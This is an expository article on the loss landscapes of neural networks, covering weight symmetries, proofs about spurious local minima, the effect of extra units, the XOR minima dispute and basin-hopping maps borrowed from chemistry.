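# Loss landscapes over neural-network weights: their structure and what it means for optimisers and benchmarks

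## Training as a search over weights

A loss landscape is the set of all possible settings of a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers), together with a distance between settings and the network's error at each one. Training a network means searching this set for a setting with low error. The name comes from picturing each setting as a point on a map and its error as the height of the ground there, so that training becomes a walk downhill. The number of valleys, whether they connect, and how steep their sides are all affect how hard the search is and which search method suits it.

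Two research communities study loss landscapes. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who develop search methods modelled loosely on natural selection, took the idea of a "fitness landscape" from biology. Deep learning researchers, who train networks with many layers, mostly by following the slope of the loss, tend to say "loss landscape" or "loss surface". The two vocabularies overlap only partly.

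### What a network computes

A neural network consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. The two activation functions that matter most here are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

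In a feedforward network the neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. With one hidden layer of M tanh units and a single output, the whole network is the formula

f(x) = s + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_M tanh(w_M·x + b_M),

where a₁ to a_M are the outgoing weights and s is the bias of the output. From here on "weights" means all the adjustable numbers, biases included.

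A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of M units and d′ outputs has Md incoming weights, M hidden biases, Md′ outgoing weights and d′ output biases. With 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 1 output, the total is 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 weights. With 10 hidden units instead of 2, it is 20 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 41.

The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a fixed set of examples. For numerical answers, a common choice is the sum of squared errors, L = Σ (f(x) − y)², taken over all examples x with correct answer y. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities the network gives to the classes with the correct labels. In the exclusive-or problem (XOR), the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Bosman (2019) notes in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that a network needs at least two hidden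 neurons to solve XOR, which is why the 9-weight network appears so often in this literature. If all its weights are zero except an output bias of 0.5, that network answers 0.5 in all four cases, and the sum of squared errors is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Each setting of the nine weights gives a loss.

During training, the examples stay fixed and only the weights change, so the loss is a function of the weights alone. Training is therefore a search in a space with one dimension per weight, 9 for the small network and 41 for the larger one. The search minimises loss on the training set, but the ultimate goal is low error on examples the network has not seen. The space is continuous, so it is impossible to try every point. Even a coarse grid of ten values per weight is impractical, since it would require computing the loss 10⁹ times for the small network and 10⁴¹ times for the larger one.

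The weight space is also unbounded. A weight has no meaning by itself, as Bosman points out, and can take any real value, whereas each variable in many engineering problems stands for a limited resource and so has a smallest and a largest value. Practitioners start training from small random weights near zero, since large ones push tanh units onto the nearly flat parts of their curve, but training can then move the weights outside that range. To sample the landscape at random, one must therefore first choose bounds.

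### From gene combinations to weights

The landscape picture goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 compared the possible combinations of genes to a terrain. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) describes how he drew it like a topographical map, with peaks for combinations of high adaptive value and valleys for low ones. Wright knew that his two-dimensional drawing left out a great deal, because he estimated that the real field of gene combinations would need about 9,000 dimensions.

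The modern definition of a fitness landscape, which Bosman takes from the bioinformatician Peter Stadler, has three parts: a set X of candidate solutions, a notion d of distance or neighbourhood on X, and an objective function g that gives each candidate a number. For a neural network, X is the set of all weight settings, d is normally Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and g is the loss. Biologists look for high fitness and network trainers look for low loss, but the difference is only a change of sign.

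Readers from deep learning may find it odd that the definition of a landscape includes a distance, because they usually take the distance for granted. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), for instance, describe the loss landscape in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* as the graph of the loss over the weights. But distance determines what counts as a valley. In *Landscape analysis for explainable optimization*, Liefooghe and Verel (2024) argue that the neighbourhood should match the moves the search method makes, and point out that changing the neighbourhood changes the local optima.

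The local minima that can trap a search depend on the size of its steps. For example, Rastrigin's function, a standard test problem, is g(x) = x² + 10(1 − cos 2πx) in one variable. It is a bowl with ripples on it, and it has 63 local minima, one close to each whole number from −31 to 31. A search that takes tiny steps gets stuck in whichever ripple it starts in, but one that moves from each whole number to the next is unaffected by the ripples, because 10(1 − cos 2πx) is zero at whole numbers and g is just x². Liefooghe and Verel treat it as an open question how optima for a search with steps of fixed size relate to the classical definition, which considers arbitrarily small neighbourhoods.

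### Stationary points and basins in two dimensions

The smallest useful network has one input, one tanh unit, no biases and two weights: w going in and a coming out. Its output is a·tanh(wx). Give it a single training example, input 1 with correct answer 0.5, and the loss is

L(w, a) = (a·tanh(w) − 0.5)².

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the opposite direction is the steepest way down. At a stationary point, every slope is zero. The Hessian, the square matrix of second derivatives, is used to tell the kinds of stationary point apart. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Zero eigenvalues,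 which are common in neural networks, can leave the type undetermined.

At w = a = 0, both slopes of the example are zero and the loss is 0.25. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a saddle. The loss falls when both weights increase or decrease together, and rises when they move in opposite directions.

The loss is zero wherever a·tanh(w) = 0.5. These points form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and each curve is the floor of a valley. A valley's basin of attraction is the region from which a downhill path ends on its floor. The two basins meet along the curve a = −sinh(w), which passes through the saddle. Any path between the valleys must climb to a loss of at least 0.25, and that climb is the barrier between them.

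The number of minima in this landscape depends on the definition. Bosman first defines a local minimum as a point strictly lower than all its neighbours. By that definition there are none, because every point on a valley floor has equally good neighbours along the floor. Liefooghe and Verel require only that no neighbour is better, which gives infinitely many minima. Counting each connected set of minima as one gives two. Adding a second training example, with input 2 and correct answer 0.6, reduces the zero-loss points from two valleys to two isolated points, roughly (1.146, 0.612) and (−1.146, −0.612).

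Researchers in evolutionary computation describe landscapes by properties that Bosman groups into modality, structure, separability and searchability. Statistical measures can estimate each from samples.

- Modality is the number of minima or basins, along with their sizes and shapes. Large basins are easier to find.
- Structure covers ruggedness and neutrality. A rugged landscape goes up and down many times along a path, as Rastrigin's function does. A neutral one hardly changes. The two-weight network is almost neutral in one direction once w is large: at w = 10 and a = −1 the loss is 2.25, and raising w to 11 changes it by about 0.00000001.
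- Separability means that one can optimise each variable by itself. A sum of Rastrigin functions in different variables is separable, ripples and all. The two-weight network is not, since the best a for a given w is 0.5/tanh(w).
- Searchability is how well the landscape guides a search towards its best points. In a deceptive landscape, the path to the optimum leads through worse and worse values.

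Unlike the other properties, searchability depends on the search method. Bosman doubts that anyone can measure a problem's difficulty independently of the method, since a problem that a population-based method fails to solve may be easy for one that follows the gradient.

### Two families of optimiser

Gradient descent repeats one step, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the list of all weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is a small number called the learning rate. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output layer backwards. This takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the loss once, which makes training with billions of weights possible. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous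 step to the current one to smooth out oscillation. Adam, a widely used refinement, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. All these methods take local steps, so their progress depends on the curvature near the current point. Plain gradient descent is slow when the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is large, a condition called bad conditioning.

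Gradient-free methods use only the value of the loss, one number per weight setting tried, and most of them keep a population of settings. A genetic algorithm selects the better members, combines parts of two parents (crossover) and adds random changes (mutation). Differential evolution adds a scaled copy of the difference between two members to a third, mixes the result with a current member, and replaces that member if the new setting is no worse. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate has a velocity that is adjusted towards the best point it has visited and the best point found by its neighbours or the whole swarm. Evolution strategies draw candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shift its centre towards the better ones. The best-known of these, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), also learns the shape of the distribution, so the distribution can stretch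 along a narrow valley; for 41 weights, describing that shape takes 861 numbers. Gradient-free methods need no derivatives and run easily in parallel. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (Urfalioglu and Arikan, 2011) gives the traditional case for them, which is that the error function has many local optima, so local search generally ends somewhere suboptimal. Whether it does depends on how many minima there are and how bad they are, and any answer must first account for the fact that most minima belong to enormous families.

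### Copies of the same network

In the two-weight network, (1.146, 0.612) and (−1.146, −0.612) compute the same function because tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels that change. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their weights and biases, also leaves the function unchanged, because the order of the units is arbitrary. A change to the weights that keeps the network's output the same for every input is a symmetry of the weight space.

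A layer of M tanh units has M! × 2^M equivalent weight settings, because the units can be put in M! orders and each unit can have either of 2 signs. For M = 2, write A and B for the two units with all their weights, and −A for A with its signs reversed. The eight equivalent settings are (A, B), (−A, B), (A, −B), (−A, −B), (B, A), (−B, A), (B, −A) and (−B, −A). For M = 10 there are 10! × 2^10 = 3,715,891,200. The number of copies due to sign flips doubles with every unit added. Bosman writes that this redundancy grows linearly with the size of the layer, but that is true only of the number of units that can be flipped.

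It has long been known that if a network has one hidden layer of M tanh units and none is redundant, its function is given by exactly M! × 2^M different settings of the weights, all related by swapping hidden units and flipping their signs. No other setting with the same number of units gives the same function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent proof. The result requires that every hidden unit depend on the input and contribute to the output, and that no two have the same incoming weights and bias, up to sign. Swaps and sign flips don't change the norm of the weight vector, so all these settings lie on a single hypersphere centred on the origin, as Urfalioglu and Arikan describe.

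Adding hidden layers multiplies the number of equivalent copies of each solution. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) counts only the copies created by reordering units, which exist whatever the activation function. With n units in each hidden layer, their number is n! to the power of the number of hidden layers. With tanh, flipping signs creates more copies, so a network with two hidden layers of ten units has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ copies of every solution in total.

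Swapping two units in a layer turns a minimum into an equivalent copy, and a path between the two can pass through further stationary points. Brea and colleagues start at a minimum and force two units of a layer closer together, adjusting all the other weights to keep the loss low, until the two have identical incoming weights. The units can then be swapped without changing the loss, and retracing the path with them swapped leads to a copy of the starting minimum. Because both ends are minima, there must be a saddle somewhere on the path. The points where the incoming weights coincide are also stationary, and each lies on a plateau with at least as many flat directions as the next layer has units. For a single hidden layer of ten units, the paper's lower bound gives at least 4.5 times as many of these points as copies of the global minimum. In theory they can be either minima or saddles.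 In numerical tests on a toy problem and on the MNIST handwritten digits, some were saddles.

The copies are mostly harmless to a single gradient descent run, which needs to find only one of them. They cause more trouble for methods that combine several candidates. Suppose one parent in a genetic algorithm is (A, B) and the other is (B, A). Both are perfect, but a child that takes its first unit from the first parent and its second from the other is (A, A), which has lost B. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this the competing conventions problem. Averaging also fails in the two-weight network, where the midpoint between the two solutions is the origin, which is the saddle.

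One remedy is to fold the space so that only one copy of each solution remains, for example by flipping every unit until its bias is positive and then sorting the units by bias. Some groups reported gains from this, each on one test problem, while others found no gain or even a loss. Urfalioglu and Arikan give a plausible explanation, which is that the fold may pass close to the solution, so that candidates near the fold are drawn towards the removed copy just beyond it and get stuck. In their example, two units have two weights each and the solution is (2, 1, −2, 3). Sorting by the first weight puts the fold √8 from the solution, and sorting by the second puts it √2 away. With a rule that keeps the fold as far from the solution as possible, they reported consistent improvements for both differential evolution and CMA-ES.

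A count of minima is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what is being counted. If a network with ten tanh units has exactly one best function and no redundant unit, one author may count functions and report a single global minimum, while another counts weight settings and reports 3,715,891,200, and both are right. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Şimşek and co-workers that adding one neuron per layer to a minimal tanh network joins all these copies into one connected set. An author who counts connected sets would then go from billions to one after adding a single unit.

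*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each copy of a minimum is therefore part of a continuous surface that extends to infinity, so there are infinitely many minimum points. Other changes besides reordering and rescaling can also leave the loss unchanged. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, the unit outputs zero for all of them, and small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss.

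## Proofs about minima, and complete counts in small networks

Spurious minima are local minima whose loss is above the lowest the network can reach. Unlike symmetry copies, they can make training fail, because a downhill search that enters the basin of one stays there. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network have no spurious minima and that others have exponentially many. The results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about the activation function, the data and the number of units.

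### Hardness, and networks without an activation function

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that training can be hard even with three neurons. Their network has n inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the task is to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples exactly. This task is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. So no known optimiser, with or without gradients, can quickly train this network on every data set. But the proof relies on data sets built to encode another hard problem, and its neurons have only two output values, which leaves no gradient to follow. The result therefore implies little about smooth units and ordinary data.

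At the other extreme are linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. A two-layer linear network with one input and one unit per layer outputs w₂w₁x. If it is trained on input 1 with correct answer 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. Both are zero only if w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero, or if w₁ = w₂ = 0. At the origin the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2 and −2, so it is a saddle. The loss is therefore not convex, and it has infinitely many minima, but none of them is spurious.

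Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the same holds for larger networks with one linear hidden layer and squared error. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) lists their assumptions: the input and output have the same size, the hidden layer is narrower than both, two matrices computed from the data are invertible, and a third has no repeated eigenvalues. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the result holds at any depth, and Kenji Kawaguchi proved it in the 2016 paper. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends it to every convex (bowl-shaped) differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, spurious minima can appear.

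Depth does change the saddles. With three layers the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and at the origin every second derivative is zero. The loss falls if all three weights grow together, but very slowly. When each weight reaches 0.1, the loss has dropped only from 1 to 0.998. Gradient descent that starts near such a point can take a long time to leave.

A linear network computes a linear function however deep it is, so it can't solve XOR. These theorems show that multiplying layers of weights together doesn't by itself create spurious minima.

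### Spurious minima with one hidden layer or less

Activation functions can create suboptimal local minima even in a single neuron. Suppose a tanh unit has one weight w and two training examples, input 10 with target −0.5 and input 0.1 with target 0.9. The loss, the sum of squared errors, has a minimum of 0.82 at w ≈ −0.05, where the unit fits the first example but not the second. It has another minimum of 2.25 at w ≈ 14.7, where the unit fits only the second example. Between them, the loss rises to 2.99. Near w = 14.7, the output for the first example is almost exactly 1 and barely changes with w, so that example provides almost no gradient to move w back towards the better minimum.

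If the unit has d inputs, and each input has two such examples in which all the other inputs are zero, the loss is a sum of d separate functions, one per weight. Each function has two minima, so the loss has 2^d, only one of which is global. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 minima, with losses from about 16 to 45. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1996 that the number of minima can grow exponentially in this way for a single neuron with squared error. The number of minima alone doesn't make the problem hard. This loss is separable, so 20 one-dimensional searches find the global minimum.

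The minima in these examples might be a side effect of data that no setting of the weights can fit. Safran and Shamir (2017) ruled out that explanation in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* by using a teacher–student problem. A fixed network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers, and a student network of the same design has to learn them, so zero loss is always possible. Each network sums the outputs of k ReLU units with no biases and with outgoing weights fixed at 1. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the population loss is half the squared error averaged over that whole distribution. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

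Safran and Shamir proved that this problem has spurious minima for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with positive loss, then used exact arithmetic to verify three bounds there: the gradient has length at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ > 0, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B nearby. At distance t from that point, the loss is therefore higher by at least

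−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some tiny distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at the centre, so the point in the ball with the lowest loss lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. The loss can't fall to zero over so short a distance, so the minimum is spurious.

The smallest example has six student units and six teacher units. Five student units each almost copy a different teacher unit. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 instead of the correct value of 1. The loss is 0.025.

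Gradient descent also often ends in these minima, especially in larger networks. In 1,000 runs at each size, 0.3% ended in a spurious minimum with 6 units, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. With a 19-unit teacher, adding one extra student unit lowered the rate from 93.4% to 49.1%. No run with two or more extra units ended in a spurious minimum, though the experiments only went up to 20 student units.

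### What an extra unit does to a minimum

To see why an extra unit helps, and why it sometimes doesn't, start from a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_rσ(w_r·x), at a stationary point. For each example x, let e(x) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The slopes of the loss for unit 1 are

∂L/∂a₁ = Σ e(x) σ(w₁·x) and ∂L/∂w₁ = a₁ Σ e(x) σ′(w₁·x) x,

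and both are zero. Now replace unit 1 with two units that have the same incoming weights w₁ and the outgoing weights βa₁ and (1 − β)a₁, where β is any number. Together they contribute exactly what unit 1 did, so f and every e(x) stay the same. The slope for each new outgoing weight is the old sum Σ e(x) σ(w₁·x), which is zero. The slopes for the incoming weights are the old ones multiplied by β and 1 − β, so they are zero too, and the other units notice no difference. Every value of β therefore gives a stationary point. A single stationary point of the small network has become a whole line of them in the larger one, all with the same loss.

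Suppose the original point was a strict minimum. Whether the points on the line are minima depends on what happens when the two copies separate. Move the incoming weights of one copy by (1 − β)v and those of the other by −βv, for a small vector v. The first-order effects cancel, and the loss changes by about

½ β(1 − β) · a₁ Σ e(x) σ″(w₁·x) (v·x)².

If the part after the dot is positive for every v, the points with β between 0 and 1 are minima and those outside that range are saddles. If it is negative for every v, the reverse holds. If its sign depends on v, every point on the line except β = 0 and β = 1 is a saddle. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari worked this out in 2000. An extra unit thus turns some minima into saddles and leaves others as minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proved that an extra unit can't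 turn a strict saddle, one with a direction of negative curvature, into a minimum.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied which of Safran and Shamir's minima survive. They replaced the individual weights with the dot products of the student's weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. These dot products obey exact equations that don't depend on the number of inputs. The spurious minima turn out to form families, according to how many student units point away from the teacher unit they should match. The correctly aligned units adjust to offset the error of the reversed ones, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn them back. Here is where gradient descent ended in 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher:

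| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one unit removes the family of minima with a single reversed unit, but the families with two or more remain. Their members in the wider network are new arrangements that use the extra unit, so one can't find them by attaching an idle unit to an old minimum. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because in a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in 64% of runs with 18 units and 77.5% with 19. Both sets of results show that extra units help.

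Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* that adding units, however many, does not always remove every spurious minimum of the population loss. Their teacher has two inputs and three ReLU units, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, the loss has a spurious minimum at every student width from three upwards. They located one for three student units by a method like Safran and Shamir's, then showed that one of its units can be split into any number of copies and the point remains a minimum, which is the favourable case for β above.

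They also found a remedy. A ReLU is half an absolute value plus half a linear function, max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z, so the whole network is a sum of absolute values plus a linear part. Under normally distributed inputs the errors in the two parts are uncorrelated, and the loss splits into

(loss of the absolute-value part) + ⅛ ‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖²,

where the wᵢ and vₖ are the directions of the student's and teacher's units and the sᵢ and tₖ their strengths. The same weights have to serve both terms, and a spurious minimum can be a compromise between them. If the network also has a skip connection, a trainable linear term that runs straight from input to output, that term can absorb the second part on its own. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that every local minimum with non-negative outgoing weights then has zero loss, provided that the teacher's outgoing weights are positive, its directions lie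 in a common plane and the student has at least as many units as the teacher. Generative AI played a large part in finding the proofs, and the proof-checking language Lean has verified them.

The authors expect that the condition about the plane is unnecessary, but they haven't proved it. Their theorem covers a single hidden layer, so we don't know whether skip connections have the same effect in deep networks, where they are standard. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges, because it describes only the landscape.

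### More units than training examples

Practitioners train on a finite set of examples, and a network can fit any answers to them once one of its layers has more units than there are examples. Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein proved in 2017 that almost all local minima of such a network are global if it uses squared error and a smooth activation function, and if no layer after the wide one is wider than the layer before it.

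A sublevel set contains all weight settings whose loss is at or below some value. If every sublevel set is connected, the landscape has just one valley, and all global minima are connected within it. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved this for networks whose first hidden layer has twice as many units as there are training examples. The proof also requires the later layers to get narrower towards the output and the activation function to be piecewise linear and strictly increasing or decreasing, which includes the leaky ReLU but not the ReLU itself. A weaker result holds if some hidden layer merely has more units than there are examples. In that case, there is a path from any starting point along which the loss never rises and gets arbitrarily close to its lowest value.

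Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the width for the single-valley result from 2N to N + 1, where N is the number of examples. Each unit in the first layer produces a list of N numbers, one per example. With N + 1 units, at least one list must be a weighted sum of the others, so one can gradually transfer that unit's outgoing weights to the other units without changing the network's output. The unit's incoming weights can then change freely, because the unit no longer affects the output. By repeating this, one can turn the first layer of any network into the first layer of any other without changing the loss, and an earlier theorem covers the remaining layers.

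With N units the trick fails, and in some cases the conclusion is false too. The outputs of the N units on the N examples form a square table, and swapping two units swaps two of its columns, which reverses the sign of the determinant. A path of global minima between the original and swapped networks would have to pass through a table with determinant zero, and such a table can't produce N linearly independent answers. So the two minima are disconnected. The argument applies only when there are at least as many network outputs as hidden units, which is unusual in practice.

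To meet the width requirement on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, the first layer would need 60,001 units and about 47 million weights. Even at that width, a single valley can contain flat spurious minima, from which a search has to move sideways before it can go down. Nguyen notes that connected sublevel sets don't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. The spurious minima that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every width don't contradict the result, because they occur in the population loss, which averages over infinitely many inputs, and no network has more units than that.

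For widths in between, Şimşek and colleagues counted. They assume a smooth activation function and a smallest network, with r* units, that fits the data perfectly in only one way apart from the order of its units. In a wider network of m units, the global minima they describe form the single connected set mentioned earlier, and this set is made of flat pieces. With r* = 2 and m = 3 there are 12 pieces, and with r* = 3 and m = 4 there are 60. Every stationary point of a network too small to fit the data also reappears, through duplicated units, as a collection of flat pieces with positive loss. For a smaller network with r units, their number is

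G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^m, summed over i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of r. This is the number of ways to distribute m units over r originals so that each original gets at least one.

Suppose r* = 30. With one spare unit, each stationary point of the 29-unit network produces 6.6 times as many pieces as the global minima have. With 300 units, all the pieces from smaller networks together number less than 0.004% of those belonging to the global minima, provided the smaller networks don't have too many distinct stationary points. In the experiments, with a four-unit teacher and 50 random starts, five-unit students found a global minimum only some of the time, while 45-unit students always did. The counts fit this pattern but don't fully explain it, because each piece has zero volume and the number of pieces doesn't determine how often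 a search will pass near one.

### Arguments from random functions

In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues made a different argument, about high-dimensional functions in general. At a minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a stationary point in 41 dimensions would have a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of being a minimum, or about one in two trillion. These curvatures aren't really independent, so they used a result from physics about random Gaussian functions. The higher the value of such a function at a stationary point, the larger the share of directions that curve downwards. High stationary points are therefore almost all saddles, and minima occur only near the bottom. They then located stationary points of small networks trained on shrunken images, and found that the share of downward-curving directions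 did rise with the loss. They concluded that saddles, which slow gradient descent, are a bigger obstacle than bad minima.

But the loss of a network isn't a random function, and Auer's construction has minima at every height, no matter how many inputs there are. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with 20 units and 20 inputs, the network had 400 weights, and 94% of runs ended at a point where all 400 eigenvalues of the Hessian were positive, so minima are clearly not rare. These minima had a low average loss of 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for always answering with the teacher's average output. That fits the claim that high stationary points are mostly saddles, but not the stronger claim that searches don't get stuck.

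Anna Choromanska and colleagues proposed a more specific model, also in 2014. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it, or nothing if any unit on the path is off. Choromanska and colleagues assumed that each path has its own independent random input, that each path is on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, and that the weights lie on a sphere. The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet with random interactions. Mathematicians had already counted the stationary points of that model. In large systems, its minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy and are exponentially rare above that band. If the same were true of real networks, nearly all the minima of a large network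 would be about equally good.

Real networks break these assumptions. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units has 200 paths, but they share 130 weights and two inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer lies on 20 paths, and when it switches off, all 20 switch off together. Whether it is on depends on inputs and weights that the model assumes are unrelated to it. So the spin-glass result isn't a theorem about neural networks, although its conclusion that most minima have similar losses may still be right.

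### The dispute over XOR

The 9-weight XOR network is small enough to study completely, but researchers disagreed about its minima for a decade. In *Analysis of Simple Neural Networks*, a 1988 master's report at Berkeley, Chinrungrueng classified the local minima of this network and some relatives. He counted the symmetric copies of each type and worked out what fraction of the weight space lies in their basins of attraction. Leonard Hamey published "XOR has no local minima" ten years later.

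In the meantime, Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Egbert Boers had proved that an even smaller XOR network, with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, has no spurious minima. Their 1999 analysis of the 9-weight network explains much of the disagreement. According to *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), they found no spurious minima as long as the hidden units aren't saturated, meaning stuck on the flat part of their curve, but minima do appear once some weights are effectively infinite. A computer can easily mistake a plateau that still slopes very slightly downwards for a minimum, because standard double precision stores tanh(20) as exactly 1, which makes the computed gradient zero. The answer to whether XOR has local minima therefore depended on whether researchers counted these plateaus.

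Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found a spurious minimum in the XOR network with three hidden units, so adding units made the loss landscape worse in this case. XOR has four training examples, so the result contradicted an earlier published claim that a network with one fewer hidden unit than training examples has no spurious minima.

### Mapping a landscape with methods from chemistry

Mehta and colleagues avoided the plateaus by adding a regularisation penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squares of all weights, including biases. The penalty raises the loss when weights are very large, so plateaus no longer stretch to infinity and the stationary points become isolated. Their network has tanh units and two outputs, one for each possible answer, and they trained it with cross-entropy. With h hidden units it has 5h + 2 weights, so the largest network, with six hidden units, has 32.

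Their method comes from chemistry, where researchers map the energy of a molecule as a function of the positions of its atoms. Stable shapes are minima, and a reaction goes from one minimum to another over a transition state, a saddle with exactly one downward direction.

1. Start at a minimum, change all the weights at random, and run a downhill search to the nearest minimum. Accept or reject the new minimum with a rule that usually prefers lower losses but sometimes allows a higher one. Repeat many times and keep a list of the minima found. This procedure is called basin-hopping.
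2. Choose two minima from the list and stretch a chain of intermediate weight settings between them. Adjust the chain until it follows a low route, as an elastic band would settle into a mountain pass.
3. From each high point of the chain, climb along the one direction of downward curvature while going down in all the others. This leads to a transition state.
4. From the transition state, follow the steepest way down on both sides. The two minima at the ends are directly connected, and if either is new, it goes on the list.
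5. Repeat for more pairs until no new stationary points turn up.

The results are drawn as a disconnectivity graph, a tree with the loss on the vertical axis. Each minimum is the tip of a branch at the height of its loss, and two branches join at the lowest height that a path between their minima must climb to. For the one-weight neuron described earlier, the tree has tips at 0.82 and 2.25 that join at 2.99. A landscape that is easy to search is shaped like a funnel. Its tree has one long trunk and short side branches, so a search crosses only low barriers on its way down.

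No finite search can prove that such a list is complete, and Mehta and colleagues call theirs nearly exhaustive. To check it, they tightened their numerical thresholds at the smallest penalty and retried the connections between all pairs of minima, but found nothing new.

As hidden units were added, the number of minima grew rapidly and the number of transition states grew faster still, but the minima got better. With one or two hidden units, some minima classified the four XOR cases wrongly. From three units upwards, at a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁶, every minimum on the graph fitted all four, and the spread in loss between minima shrank by a factor of about 5,000 between two units and three. Most of the graphs omit the point where all weights are zero, which is a bad minimum at every size and penalty because of XOR's symmetry. At that point the network gives each answer a probability of one half,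 and its errors on the four cases cancel exactly in the second derivatives that could have produced a downhill direction. Only the upward curvature of the penalty remains in those directions.

As the penalty λ rises, minima and transition states merge and disappear in pairs, leaving fewer minima. At λ = 10⁻², the six-unit network has just two minima on its graph, and in one of them three of the six hidden units have weights of zero. Mehta and colleagues proved that a stationary point stays stationary when a unit with all its weights at zero is added. With a penalty, duplicating a unit doesn't have the same effect, because two copies add more to the penalty than one. The two-unit solution of XOR becomes a saddle in larger networks, with one downward direction for every extra unit.

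David Wales, who worked on that study, has applied the same approach to bigger problems. He and his colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST digits had a landscape with a single funnel. In 2020 Philipp Verpoort, Alpha Lee and Wales compared networks of different depths. Shallow networks and those with plenty of data had funnelled landscapes. Deep networks trained on little data had more minima, but these had similar losses and low barriers between them. The three researchers contrasted this with glass-forming materials, whose landscapes have high barriers that can trap a system for a very long time, and argued that this difference explains why simple gradient methods succeed.

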